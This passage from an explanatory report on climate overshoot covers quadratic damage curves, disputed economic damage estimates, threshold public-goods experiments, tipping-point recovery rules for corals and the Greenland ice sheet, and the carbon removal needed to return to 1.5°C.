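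One can estimate *a* from DICE-2023, the latest version of the climate-economy model by William Nordhaus of Yale University. Damage in DICE reaches 3.12% of world output at 3°C, according to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which uses the model. Dividing by 3² makes *a* about 0.35% of output.

| Step | Added damage each year | With a = 0.35% of output |
|---|---|---|
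| 1.0°C to 1.1°C | 0.21a | 0.07% |
| 1.5°C to 1.6°C | 0.31a | 0.11% |
| 2.0°C to 2.1°C | 0.41a | 0.14% |

In a world economy of $100 trillion a year, warming from 1.5°C to 1.6°C would cost about $110 billion a year for as long as the extra warming lasted.

On such a curve, each tenth of a degree causes more damage than the last, so missing the 1.5°C limit strengthens the case for preventing further warming. The tenth above 1.5°C causes about 50% more damage than the tenth above 1.0°C, and the tenth above 2.0°C causes more still. The damage already done does not affect the benefit of preventing the next tenth.

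The curve also has no threshold below which warming is harmless. Damage rises smoothly through the Paris limit, from 1.96a at 1.4°C to 2.25a at 1.5°C and 2.56a at 1.6°C.

Every tenth of a degree would matter even if damage rose in a straight line, as the number of people in unprecedented heat roughly does, because each tenth would add the same harm. The further claim that each tenth matters *more* than the last is true only if the damage curve bends upwards. A Royal Society report on climate economics quotes the IPCC's finding that estimates of total economic damage generally do rise non-linearly with warming, but modellers use the exact square of warming for convenience.

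### How firm the curve is

The scale of the curve is much less certain than its direction. About half of the 3.12% in DICE comes from published estimates of damage, which give a loss of 1.62% at 3°C. The modellers then add 1% for tipping points and, by their own judgement, 0.5% for whatever the studies left out. The adjustment for tipping points represents abrupt changes, such as the loss of reefs or ice sheets, as a slightly steeper smooth curve. If nobody knows at what temperatures these changes would happen, averaging over the possibilities gives a smooth curve, so the smoothness is not evidence that abrupt changes won't happen.

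Other methods give far larger losses. For decades most economists expected each degree of warming to cost 1–3% of world output, according to Harvard Magazine's *What is the Economic Impact of Climate Change on Global GDP?* (2024), which reports that Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated a loss about six times as large. *Have economists been underestimating the cost of climate change*, an Earth.Org article, describes a revised study with losses of up to 30% per degree. Morris, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling widely varying estimates of the global economic impacts from climate change*, found that estimates vary with the method, and think economists must explain why before the estimates can usefully guide policy.

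Much of the disagreement is over whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares six damage functions, four of which act on the level and two on growth. With a level effect, a year at 3°C lowers that year's output by a few per cent, and the loss ends if the warming does. Losses from a growth effect accumulate over time. One growth-based estimate in *AI worsens climate change* is that warming of 3°C lowers annual growth by about 0.6%. If that means 0.6 percentage points, the accumulated loss passes the 3.12% loss in DICE in the sixth year and reaches about a quarter of output after 50 years.

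The difference matters a great deal for overshoot because, if warming slows growth, a temporary overshoot leaves people permanently poorer than they would have been. Cooling restores the growth rate, but the economy resumes growing from a lower base. However, growth effects are hard to estimate, and projecting them far ahead can produce absurd results. In one of the growth functions in the comparison, the gains to cold countries grow without limit and by the next century far outweigh the catastrophic losses of hot ones.

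In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a well-known estimate of such losses in *Nature*, which they retracted on 3 December 2025. The paper estimated that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049 and reduce world income by 19% within 26 years. Retraction Watch (2025) describes the two published critiques that led to the retraction. One traced much of the result to anomalies in the economic data for Uzbekistan. The paper projected a 62% loss of output by 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, but without the Uzbek data the projected loss was in line with them.

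In the other critique, Christof Schötz argued that the paper understated its uncertainty. Regions in the same economic zone tend to boom and slump together, so they are not independent evidence. By Schötz's calculation, the results were no longer statistically significant after correcting for this.

The Potsdam researchers accepted most of the criticism. PIK's statement *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says that *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction and that the researchers would submit a new version. They revised their estimate of the economic loss from 19% to 17%. According to an Associated Press report in The Independent, their estimate of the chance that damage by mid-century will exceed the cost of acting fell from 99% to 91%. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores many strong correlations between distant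 regions. The researchers replied that the correlations weaken with distance.

The small change in the headline figure may make it look more certain than it is, because Schötz objected to the error margin and the revision has not settled that objection. By then, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had recently used the paper to update the climate scenarios they publish, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

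These criticisms don't cast doubt on the IPCC's heat figures, which come from physics and involve no estimate of income. The critics also don't conclude that warming is harmless. But it remains uncertain how much a government should pay to avoid the next tenth of a degree, and the answer could differ by a factor of six or more depending on which published estimate is used.

### Games with a known and an unknown danger point

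That uncertainty strengthens the main objection to the increment view, which is that a continuous curve gives governments no point at which to stop cutting emissions. In principle, economists can answer that governments should continue until avoiding the next tenth of a degree costs more than the damage it would do. But a country that believes the low estimates of damage will stop much earlier than one that believes the high ones, a disagreement they would avoid if everybody recognised the same danger point.

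A known threshold for disaster would also change countries' incentives. If damage rises smoothly with warming, a country that does a little less keeps all the money it saves, while the whole world shares the extra damage. With a known threshold, doing a little less could bring disaster on everyone, including that country. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, tested the difference in a laboratory at the University of Magdeburg with 300 students in groups of ten.

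Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. The cheap chips stood for ordinary emission cuts and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. A cheap chip therefore cost its buyer more than it returned, but paid the group €0.50 in total. An expensive chip lost money even for the group, unless it helped prevent a catastrophe.

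In one version of the game there was no catastrophe. In another, every player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. In the third, a computerised wheel picked the required number, between 100 and 200, after the game. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

| Danger point | Best total for the group | Average total bought | Players who kept their pledge |
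|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 49 | 33% |
| Known: 150 | 150 | 151 | 98% |
| Unknown: 100 to 200 | 200 | 77 | 18% |

Eight of the ten groups that knew the danger point avoided the catastrophe. Of the ten groups that did not know it, nine made the catastrophe certain and one reduced the risk by only 7%.

If all ten players bought all their cheap chips, the group would have 100, the bottom of the uncertain range. Each expensive chip after that lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Together with the ordinary €0.05, the buyer gets back €0.20 for each euro spent. The group gets back €2, so all the players would gain if everyone bought, but each does better by leaving the buying to the others.

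By the same reasoning, cooperation should survive when the range of uncertainty is narrow. If the danger point lies between 145 and 155, one chip lowers the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer, so buying makes sense. In theory, cooperation should break down once the range exceeds about 16 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that it broke down almost exactly there. Four out of ten groups avoided the catastrophe for certain when the range was 145 to 155, and the others kept at least a 30% chance of avoiding it, whereas every group failed when the range was 140 to 160.

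Scientists know the climate far less precisely than that. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets tipped in the past when the carbon dioxide concentration was between 350 and 550 parts per million.

Later experiments broadly agree, with some qualifications. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that players did worst when they did not know the odds of the possible danger points. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups play ten rounds and narrowed the uncertainty halfway through. A warning that located the danger point to within 10% improved cooperation, though not reliably, and one accurate to within 30% did not help.

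A larger experiment by the same researchers, with 750 players, weakens the claim that uncertainty always ruins cooperation. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports that uncertainty had no significant effect on contributions when avoiding the expected danger point took half of the players' money, but did when it took three quarters. Some groups also learned halfway through that the danger point was closer than they had thought, much as governments moved their attention from 2°C to 1.5°C. Those groups then contributed more than groups that received no warning, but the researchers concluded that this might only be enough to respect the looser limit.

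These results support a firm limit such as 1.5°C less than is often assumed. The 150-chip threshold worked because the players lost €15 if they fell short. Agreeing on a temperature limit does not create such a penalty, and a country that helps to push warming from 1.49°C to 1.51°C loses almost nothing at that moment.

The game without a catastrophe is the closest to a smooth damage curve. Barrett and Dannenberg report that 63% of its players proposed exactly 100 chips, the best total for the group, but the players then bought half as many. The rules made that total unusually easy to find, because the cheap chips ran out there, but the players fell short even after the target was clear. Barrett and Dannenberg advise negotiators to worry less about the collective target and more about enforcement. They point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which used trade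 restrictions to discourage countries from staying outside it.

Fear of a vague danger did have some effect, since groups bought 77 chips under uncertainty and 49 with no danger. But students playing for a few euros are a rough guide to governments, which bargain for decades and differ enormously in wealth, so the direction of the results is more convincing than any of the numbers.

### Peak and duration as targets

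Those who hold the increment view reply that governments can set targets even if there is no threshold beyond which harm rises sharply. Governments can agree on a maximum for peak warming and a date by which temperature must return to a stated level.

The damage curve shows how to weigh one against the other. Suppose temperature rises from 1.5°C to a peak and falls back, both in straight lines. On the curve D = aT², the damage added by the overshoot comes to

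a × degree-years × (3 + ⅔ × magnitude)

An overshoot that peaks at 1.7°C and stays above the limit for 70 years amounts to 7 degree-years and adds about 21.9a in damage. With DICE's value for a, the total over those 70 years is between 7% and 8% of one year's world output. A peak of 1.9°C with only 35 years above the limit also amounts to 7 degree-years and adds about 22.9a, so the higher peak does about 4% more damage. If damage follows a smooth curve, magnitude and duration are therefore almost interchangeable, and governments could sensibly accept a higher peak in return for a faster decline.

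A target for peak warming has the same weakness as 1.5°C because it is also an agreed limit. Governments that miss 1.7°C can move on to 1.8°C, and no sudden damage will stop them. Experimental evidence modestly supports setting one anyway. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which groups had to reach an intermediate target by the halfway point. Groups with this target were somewhat more likely to reach the final one, but the danger point was known and missing the intermediate target carried a real penalty. A maximum for peak warming could serve as the intermediate target for a return to 1.5°C, provided that governments attach a penalty to missing it.

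Weighing a higher peak against a shorter overshoot is reasonable only where each year's damage depends on that year's temperature. The frequency of extreme heat roughly follows the temperature in this way, but an ice sheet can keep melting after the air above it has cooled.

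## Coral reefs and the Greenland ice sheet: passing a tipping point for a limited time

Damage to natural systems that have a tipping point does not follow a smooth curve. Such a system can survive a brief temperature peak but collapse under a lower one that lasts longer. How long it can survive above its tipping point depends mainly on how fast it responds. Corals can die within weeks of a marine heatwave, while the Greenland ice sheet would take many centuries to melt.

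### How a stable state disappears

Möller, Högner and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, describe tipping with an equation for a single variable, x. Without the terms for the effect of one system on another, it is

rate of change of x = (x − x³ + 0.385 × T/Tc) ÷ τ

The variable x is about −1 when the system is in its present state and about +1 when it has tipped. T is the warming level, Tc is the tipping point, and τ is the timescale that sets how slowly the system changes.

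With no warming, x stops changing at −1, 0 and +1. The outer two values are stable, meaning the system drifts back to them after a small disturbance. A system just below 0 drifts back to −1, and one just above 0 drifts on to +1. Solving the equation for higher temperatures gives the following values.

| Warming | Present state | Dividing line | Tipped state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
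| Half of Tc | −0.88 | −0.20 | 1.09 |
| Tc | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| Above Tc | none | none | above 1.15 |

Warming moves the present state and the dividing line towards each other until they merge at the tipping point. Above that temperature only the tipped state remains, and the system must end up there if the warming lasts, but it starts very slowly. If warming is 10% above the tipping point and τ is 1,000 years, x moves by only about 0.04 per millennium at its slowest.

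### Why a slow system can recover

If temperature falls below the tipping point again, the present state and the dividing line reappear close together. The system may already have drifted past the line, but further cooling moves the line towards the tipped state, and the system recovers if the line overtakes it. Recovery therefore requires temperature to return to the tipping point promptly and then spend some time below it.

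Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, showed this with a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. They assumed a tipping point of 4°C and tried two overshoots. In the first, warming exceeded 4°C by one degree and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The flow fell from 9 million cubic metres a second to 2 million and stayed very weak as the planet cooled. In the second, warming exceeded 4°C by two degrees but settled at 1.5°C after 1,150 years. The flow weakened sharply and then recovered.

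The same paper compares a slow system that tips at a low temperature with a fast one that tips at a higher temperature. When warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to settle at 1.5°C, it destroyed a model ice cap but not the Amazon rainforest, because it never reached the forest's tipping point. When warming peaked at 5°C and returned in 120 years, the forest died but the ice cap survived. In these models, the fast systems limit how high the temperature can safely peak, and the slow ones limit where it can safely settle.

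The gap between a slow system's tipping point and the point of no return beyond it depends on the system's response time, how fast people can cool the planet, and the final temperature.

### The inverse-square rule

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how far and for how long a system can exceed its tipping point without tipping. In the form that the 2021 paper uses, the system is safe if

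exceedance ÷ margin < 16 × (response time ÷ time above the tipping point)²

The exceedance is peak warming minus the tipping point. The margin is the gap between the tipping point and the level where temperature finally settles. The response time is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at that level.

A hypothetical system has a tipping point of 2°C and a response time of 50 years, and warming eventually settles at 1.5°C, which leaves a margin of 0.5°C. If warming stays above 2°C for 200 years, the system can tolerate an exceedance up to the size of that margin, 0.5°C. Doubling the time to 400 years cuts the tolerable exceedance to a quarter, or 0.125°C. At 800 years it is about 0.03°C.

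The square comes from the way systems behave close to a tipping point. Let y be the system's distance from the place where the two states merge, and let t be the time since peak warming. Then, approximately,

dy/dt = a(R − rt² + ky²)

R is the exceedance at the peak, r measures how sharply temperature rises and falls around it, and a and k are constants of the system. A system exactly on the border between recovery and collapse moves along a straight line, y = ct. Putting that into the equation gives c = aR and kc² = r. Temperature is above the tipping point while rt² is less than R, which lasts for a time of 2√(R/r). Combining these results gives

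R × (time above the tipping point)² = 4 ÷ (a²k)

The right-hand side is fixed for any given system, so four times the exceedance leaves half the time.

Ritchie and co-workers tested the rule on a model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight. The tipping point in the model is about 53% of sunlight reflected, compared with 47% today. The monsoon survived when reflection exceeded the tipping point by 0.5 percentage points for about 30 years, and when it did so by 2 points, four times as much, for about 15 years.

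The derivation assumes that the exceedance is small, that temperature changes slowly compared with the system's own response, and that the temperature path looks like a parabola around its peak. In a real overshoot, temperature would rise over decades and probably fall over centuries. In the 2021 paper, the rule still agreed well with exact calculations for all four modelled systems, even though the paths were not parabolas.

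The inverse-square rule is less reliable for brief overshoots. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the tolerable exceedance is then much smaller than the rule predicts, because it is inversely proportional to the overshoot's duration rather than to the square of the duration. Halving the duration of a short overshoot would only double the tolerable exceedance, not quadruple it. Anyone who used the rule to justify a high but short peak would overestimate the safe height.

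Random variation, such as a run of hot years, can also push a system over the dividing line before average warming reaches the tipping point. Near that line, researchers can therefore give only a probability of tipping.

The response time causes the most practical difficulty because the rule squares it. Scientists can estimate it from how closely each measurement of a system resembles the one before, since a system that recovers slowly still shows the effects of its last disturbance. If measurements ten years apart have a correlation of 0.8, the system loses about a fifth of a disturbance each decade, and its response time is around 50 years. Few records are long enough to give a good estimate for a system that takes centuries to respond. In the 2021 paper, the Atlantic circulation is a slow system that can exceed its tipping point for several centuries, but Möller and colleagues count it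 among the fast ones, with a tipping time of 15 to 300 years. If its response time is uncertain by the same factor of 20, the tolerable exceedance is uncertain by a factor of 400.

### Corals above their tipping point

Warm-water corals depend on algae that live in their tissue and feed them. When the water gets too hot, corals expel the algae and turn white (bleaching), and they die if the heat continues. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, from a 2025 report that the University of Exeter coordinated, gives a central estimate of 1.2°C of warming for the reefs' tipping point, with a range of 1°C to 1.5°C. The world has already passed the central estimate. The report puts the probability that reefs will tip above 99% even if warming stops at 1.5°C without overshoot.

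A rough calculation with the inverse-square rule shows how little time fast systems have. If reefs need ten years to recover from a disturbance, and warming stays above 1.2°C for a century before settling at 1°C, the tolerable exceedance is about 0.03°C. Warming is already nearly 0.2°C above the estimated tipping point. The exact figure means little, because the rule describes one system with one tipping point and the world has thousands of reefs. But even a recovery time of 20 years would raise the tolerable exceedance to only about 0.13°C.

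The evidence that reefs are tipping comes mainly from the fourth global bleaching event, in 2023–2025, when more than 80% of the world's warm-water reefs experienced enough heat to bleach them. *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025) also cites the single year 2024, when global temperature passed 1.5°C. One year's temperature is better evidence about corals than about an ice sheet, because a single hot summer can kill corals but barely affects an ice sheet.

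McField and colleagues say that reefs have passed their tipping point, but that "it's a process" and not everything is lost. They expect decline to accelerate, at different speeds in different places. They think functional reefs could survive on a meaningful scale if warming fell back below 1.2°C after a short overshoot and eventually reached 1°C. They also want overfishing, sewage and fertiliser run-off reduced to keep more reefs alive until the water cools.

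Other writers doubt that one global threshold suits such varied ecosystems. Oceanographic Magazine's *Vive la resilient don't write off our corals just yet* accepts that heat has killed much coral, but points to reefs that have resisted it remarkably well. A 2026 ScienceAlert article calls a simultaneous tipping point for all corals that year unlikely, though it reports that some reefs have already passed the point of no return. The 1.2°C figure is probably best understood as a summary of many local tipping points. If so, reefs would disappear one after another as the planet warms, and every tenth of a degree would affect which ones survive.

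Reefs therefore benefit somewhat from a lower peak and a shorter overshoot, but returning to 1.5°C does not make them safe, because a world that settles there stays permanently above the corals' 1.2°C threshold.

### Greenland and the time allowed for return

The Greenland ice sheet holds enough water to raise the sea by about seven metres. Melting speeds itself up by lowering the ice sheet's surface and by wetting the snow, which makes it darker so that it absorbs more sunlight. In *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023) looked for the ice sheet's tipping point with two independent models. In Yelmo-REMBO, almost all the ice eventually disappears if warming stays above 1.7°C. In PISM-dEBM, the ice sheet shrinks in stages and the rest collapses above 2.3°C.

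They then simulated overshoots in which temperature rose until 2100, fell to a chosen level over 100 to 10,000 years, and stayed there for another 100,000 years. When warming returned to 1.5°C or less by 2200, the ice sheet survived in both models. Its long-term fate depended on the temperature in 2200, not the peak in 2100, because a century is too short for the ice to respond fully. Some ice still melted, and when temperature fell more slowly, the melt raised sea level by up to several metres before the ice sheet recovered.

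The highest peaks in these runs were more than 6°C, but the paper does not explain how anyone would cool the planet that fast. At 220 billion tonnes of net carbon removal per tenth of a degree, going from 6°C to 1.5°C in a century would take about 99 billion tonnes a year, more than twice what people now emit. The result is more useful for small overshoots. UNEP's best case, which peaks at 1.8°C, would be above the tipping point in Yelmo-REMBO for a few decades, a very short time for an ice sheet. If warming stayed at 1.8°C permanently, Greenland would eventually lose nearly all of its ice in the same model.

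The tipping point is lower in other models. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) describes an earlier model in which the only stable ice sheet at 1.6°C had about 15% of the present volume. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) uses a much simpler model in which the ice sheet tips at 1.52°C. If that figure is right, a return to 1.5°C would leave Greenland 0.02°C below its tipping point, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of global temperature.

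### Hysteresis and a return to only 1.5°C

In the cases described so far, the ice sheet did not tip because temperature fell soon enough. Once a system has tipped, it may need much more cooling to recover. In the equation with x, the tipped state is stable even when warming is zero. It disappears only when T reaches −Tc, so a system that tipped at 2°C of warming would recover only if the planet became 2°C colder than it was in pre-industrial times. The equation is symmetrical for convenience, so this figure is not a literal estimate, but Möller and colleagues expect that returning to pre-industrial conditions would often fail to reverse tipping.

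Greenland is a more realistic example. In Yelmo-REMBO, the ice disappears above 1.7°C of warming, but after a complete loss it does not regrow until warming is about half a degree lower, at roughly 1.2°C. Between those two temperatures, Greenland can be ice-covered or nearly bare, depending on its history. At about 0.9°C the ice only partly regrows, leaving the sea around two metres higher. The ice returns to nearly its present volume when warming falls to 0.5°C.

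In that model, how much ice remains at 1.5°C of warming depends on the overshoot that came before. The ice sheet would survive if temperatures returned to 1.5°C within a few centuries. If they took more than 5,000 years to return from a high peak, most of the ice would be lost and would not regrow at 1.5°C, even though 1.5°C is below the temperature at which it was lost.

In the PISM-dEBM simulations, by contrast, the ice sheet always regrew to the size that the final temperature could support, although this took tens of thousands of years. This is partly because the bedrock rises once the weight of the ice is gone, which lifts the surface into colder air. Both models include this effect, but Bochow and colleagues could not fully explain why it helps so much more in PISM-dEBM. Hysteresis is therefore a serious possibility for Greenland but has not been established. For people alive in the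 next few centuries, it hardly matters whether the ice would eventually regrow, since it would be gone for many generations either way.

### Tipping risk with and without a return

Möller and colleagues applied their equation to four linked systems: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon rainforest. They did not know the exact tipping points, response times or link strengths, so they ran 11,000 combinations of plausible values for each temperature path. They measured tipping risk as the share of runs in which at least one of the four systems tipped.

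| Emissions path | Peak warming | Back to 1.5°C | Tipping risk by 2300 (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 policies until 2100 | 3.30°C | after 2100 | 45% (23–71%) |
| 2020 pledges until 2100 | 2.69°C | after 2100 | 30% (10–56%) |
| Gradually stronger policies | 1.70°C | 2215 | 4% (0–24%) |
| Heavy use of carbon removal | 1.67°C | by 2100 | 2% (up to 10%) |
| Broad shift to sustainable development | 1.57°C | by 2100 | under 1% (0–7%) |

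The third and fourth paths have almost the same peak, but for the one that takes until 2215 to return, the central estimate of risk is twice as high and the upper estimate more than twice as high. Much of the range exists because the same emissions could cause considerably more or less warming than the central figure.

For peaks below 2°C, each extra tenth of a degree adds between 1 and 1.5 percentage points to the risk of tipping by 2300. This rises to more than 3 points for peaks above 2.5°C, mainly because the Amazon starts to tip. Each system tips abruptly in any one run, but the tipping temperature differs between runs, so the overall risk rises gradually with each tenth of a degree.

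Holding warming at 1.5°C forever, with no overshoot, still led to a risk above 50% over 50,000 years. Möller and colleagues conclude that warming would have to fall below 1°C to keep the long-run risk low. The ice sheets account for much of the increase in risk, and people could decide to cool the planet further at any time in those millennia. The finding is a good reason not to treat 1.5°C as the final goal, but it is much weaker evidence of what a return to 1.5°C would achieve by 2300.

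The percentages are uncertain because the strengths of the links come from a survey of experts, and the model leaves out corals, deforestation and the carbon that a dying forest or thawing permafrost would release. Möller and colleagues think these omissions make their estimates too low. The ranking of the paths is more reliable than the percentages, since it follows from peak temperature, overshoot duration and final temperature.

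### Linked systems and other complications

The inverse-square rule treats each system separately, but meltwater from Greenland flows into the North Atlantic, where it can weaken the circulation. In *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, the extra fresh water is proportional to the rate at which the ice sheet shrinks. An overshoot that the ice sheet could survive might therefore still harm the Atlantic circulation. A collapse of the circulation would also cool Greenland, which might save some of its ice.

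The one-variable equation can also mislead about speed, because it omits two effects. In *Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model*, Soons, Grafke and colleagues (2025) divided the Atlantic into several connected boxes of water and found that a faster push past the tipping point can prevent the circulation from collapsing. The North Atlantic becomes fresher at first, which makes surface currents carry more salt north in time to replace what was lost. Möller and colleagues mention the opposite effect, that rapid change could tip the circulation without any threshold temperature.

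In *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways*, a report for the British government, Dodds, Vaughan and Hayman (2024) were more cautious. They considered it unclear whether the risk of tipping is lower when a threshold is passed only briefly, or whether one extreme year could be enough. That caution seems right for corals but is less convincing for Greenland, because a few decades above the threshold do not destroy the ice sheet in two quite different models.

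Scientists have also disagreed about how the public would interpret the theory. Peter Cox, who worked on the 2021 paper, told Mongabay (*Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects*, 2021) that it is always worth trying to slow and reverse warming, even after a threshold has been passed. Another scientist, Lade, worried that people could misread the paper as permission to do nothing for a century. The paper's results for fast systems are the best evidence against that reading, since the forest and the monsoon could exceed their tipping points for only years or decades.

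The most recent review, *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (2026), recommends returning to 1.5°C within this century and then to around 1°C. Norman Steinert, one of the researchers, told CICERO that shortening an overshoot is arguably even more important than lowering its peak, although a higher peak usually means a longer overshoot. The researchers also point out that deforestation, pollution and overfishing lower the temperatures at which forests and reefs tip. Governments could reduce those pressures now, whereas cooling from 1.5°C to 1°C would take about 1,100 billion tonnes of net carbon removal, on top of whatever was needed to return to 1.5°C.

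## What a return to 1.5°C would restore in climate simulations

In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) concluded that a world that returns to 1.5°C differs from one that never exceeded it, and that governments cannot count on returning at all. They tested whether summer heat, rainfall and river flow would recover as soon as the planet cooled back to 1.5°C, as one might expect because these have no known tipping point in most places. With two Earth-system models, which represent the atmosphere, oceans, land and carbon cycle in detail, they compared a world that overshoots with one that stabilises. They also ran a simple climate model 2,237 times on one emissions path to see how much net carbon dioxide removal a return might take, and estimated how an overshoot would affect sea level and frozen ground by 2300.

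### One emissions path and 2,237 outcomes

Schleussner and colleagues chose a path on which net carbon dioxide emissions fall to zero in 2060 and stay there. The central estimate of warming on this path peaks close to 1.5°C, and if warming followed that estimate, net-negative emissions would seem unnecessary. But scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so each of the 2,237 runs has its own settings for this response. Together, the runs cover the range that the IPCC considers plausible.

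For every run that was above 1.5°C in 2060, the researchers calculated how much net removal would bring it back by 2100:

net removal = (warming in 2060 − 1.5°C) ÷ cooling per tonne removed

The cooling per tonne came from repeating the runs with 20 billion tonnes of net removal every year after 2060. For example, a run that reached 1.7°C and cooled by 0.5°C per 1,000 billion tonnes removed would need 400 billion tonnes removed to return to 1.5°C.

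Across the middle half of the runs, the requirement ranged from nothing to 400 billion tonnes, or 10 billion tonnes a year for 40 years. It was higher still in a quarter of the runs. Most of it was due to the planet warming more than expected before 2060. In some runs temperature also kept rising after net zero, and stopping that rise could take up to 200 billion tonnes by 2100 before any cooling began.

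In the 2023 essay *Overconfidence in overshoot*, Rogelj noted that paths the IPCC labels "no or limited overshoot" still carry about a one-in-six chance of reaching 2°C. Returning from 2°C to 1.5°C would take about 1,100 billion tonnes of net carbon dioxide removal, five times as much as returning from the 1.6°C that the label suggests.

The outlook has worsened since these calculations. The central estimate on the 2024 study's path peaked near 1.5°C, whereas UNEP's most optimistic scenario now peaks at about 1.8°C. At 220 billion tonnes of CO2 per tenth of a degree, returning from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would require removing about 660 billion tonnes, even if the climate responded as expected. That is more than the 400 billion tonnes that would have covered a fairly unlucky outcome on the earlier path.

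### A reserve of removal capacity

Governments will not know how strongly the real planet responds until much of the warming has happened, and an industry that removes billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would take decades to build. Schleussner and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare a "preventive capacity" able to remove several hundred billion tonnes in total, beyond what is needed for net zero. Governments could use it to stop the rise if warming turns out worse than expected, or to bring temperature down if the planet responds mildly.

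The reserve works only if governments have not already committed it to something else. Suppose, as an invented example, that the world could sustainably remove 10 billion tonnes a year but still emitted 6 billion from aviation, cement and other industries. Only 4 billion tonnes a year would be left for cooling, or 160 billion over 40 years. Many published paths use so much removal just to reach net zero that they leave little or none in reserve. Paths that plan for no removal also leave no reserve, because nobody develops the technology.

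A promised reserve might also tempt governments to cut emissions more slowly, which is the overconfidence that Schleussner and colleagues criticise. They answer that removing several hundred billion tonnes may be only just possible within sustainable limits, so governments would have to cut emissions faster to keep the reserve free. This is convincing in theory, but it depends on governments accounting for the reserve separately from the removal that offsets their emissions. The study leaves open who would pay for the reserve, and it is also uncertain whether anyone can build it.

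### Regional climates after the return

In the second part of the study, the researchers compared pairs of simulated worlds that end at about the same global temperature. In the model GFDL-ESM2M, warming either stops at 1.5°C or rises to 3°C and then returns to 1.5°C. In the Norwegian model NorESM2-LM, both worlds end with cumulative emissions of about 5,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, but one first emits about 9,200 billion tonnes and then removes 3,700 billion over a century.

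In the Norwegian model, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled temporarily during the overshoot because the Atlantic overturning circulation weakened and was slow to recover. GFDL-ESM2M produced a milder version of this pattern. Its circulation recovered about a century after the peak and ended up stronger than in the stabilisation simulation. Because these currents move heat between the hemispheres, the tropical rain belt also shifted. Global temperature was therefore a poor guide to regional climate after the peak.

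Both overshoots were about 1.5°C high, five times the overshoot in UNEP's best case. Such a large overshoot makes the differences easier to detect, but they would probably be smaller after a peak of 1.8°C. Neither simulation included extra meltwater from Greenland, which could delay or prevent the recovery of the Atlantic circulation.

More recent work has shown how much the answer depends on the model. Smith, Ramme and colleagues (2026), in *Overshoot and (ir)reversibility to 2300 in two CO2-emissions driven Earth System models*, ran a Norwegian model, NorESM2-LM, and a German model, MPI-ESM1.2-LR, on the same emissions paths. In the German model, the Atlantic circulation and regional temperatures followed global temperature down fairly closely. In the Norwegian model, the circulation took more than a century to recover. When the planet had cooled back to 1.35°C of global warming, parts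 of the North Atlantic were colder than in pre-industrial times.

Global temperature in the Norwegian model also rose again after falling. On a path with very low emissions, it reached a minimum around 2110 and then climbed until about 2160, although people were still removing more carbon dioxide than they emitted. On a path with high emissions followed by heavy removal, it rose by about 0.8°C in the second half of the 22nd century, shortly after net removal had tapered off from about 19 billion tonnes a year. Smith and colleagues attribute the second warming to heat re-emerging from the Southern Ocean and to the recovery of the Atlantic circulation. An error in the model's carbon accounts complicates the comparison, since the Norwegian model ended with about 150 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than the German one. By the usual conversion, that difference explains less than a tenth of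 a degree.

If the real planet behaves like the Norwegian model, warming could return to 1.5°C in 2100 and then exceed it again without any new emissions. The German model shows no second warming. The Norwegian model also produced the strongest regional effects in the 2024 study, so those effects may be peculiar to it. But the German model is not representative either, since Smith and colleagues note that in other models the circulation stays weak or keeps weakening after an overshoot.

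Temperature over land seems to recover better than rainfall. Dodds and colleagues used the UK Earth System Model to compare an overshoot peaking at 1.9°C with no overshoot, and found the same land temperatures in both by 2100. However, rainfall might stay lower in the tropics, particularly in the Sahel and the Indian monsoon region, though they think this needs more research. Pfleiderer, Schleussner and Sillmann (2024), in *Limited reversal of regional climate signals in overshoot scenarios*, compared many models and similarly found that temperature changes largely reversed in many regions, while drying or wetting trends continued in many places throughout the overshoot. A farmer in the Sahel could therefore benefit less from a return to 1.5°C than the drop in global average temperature would suggest.

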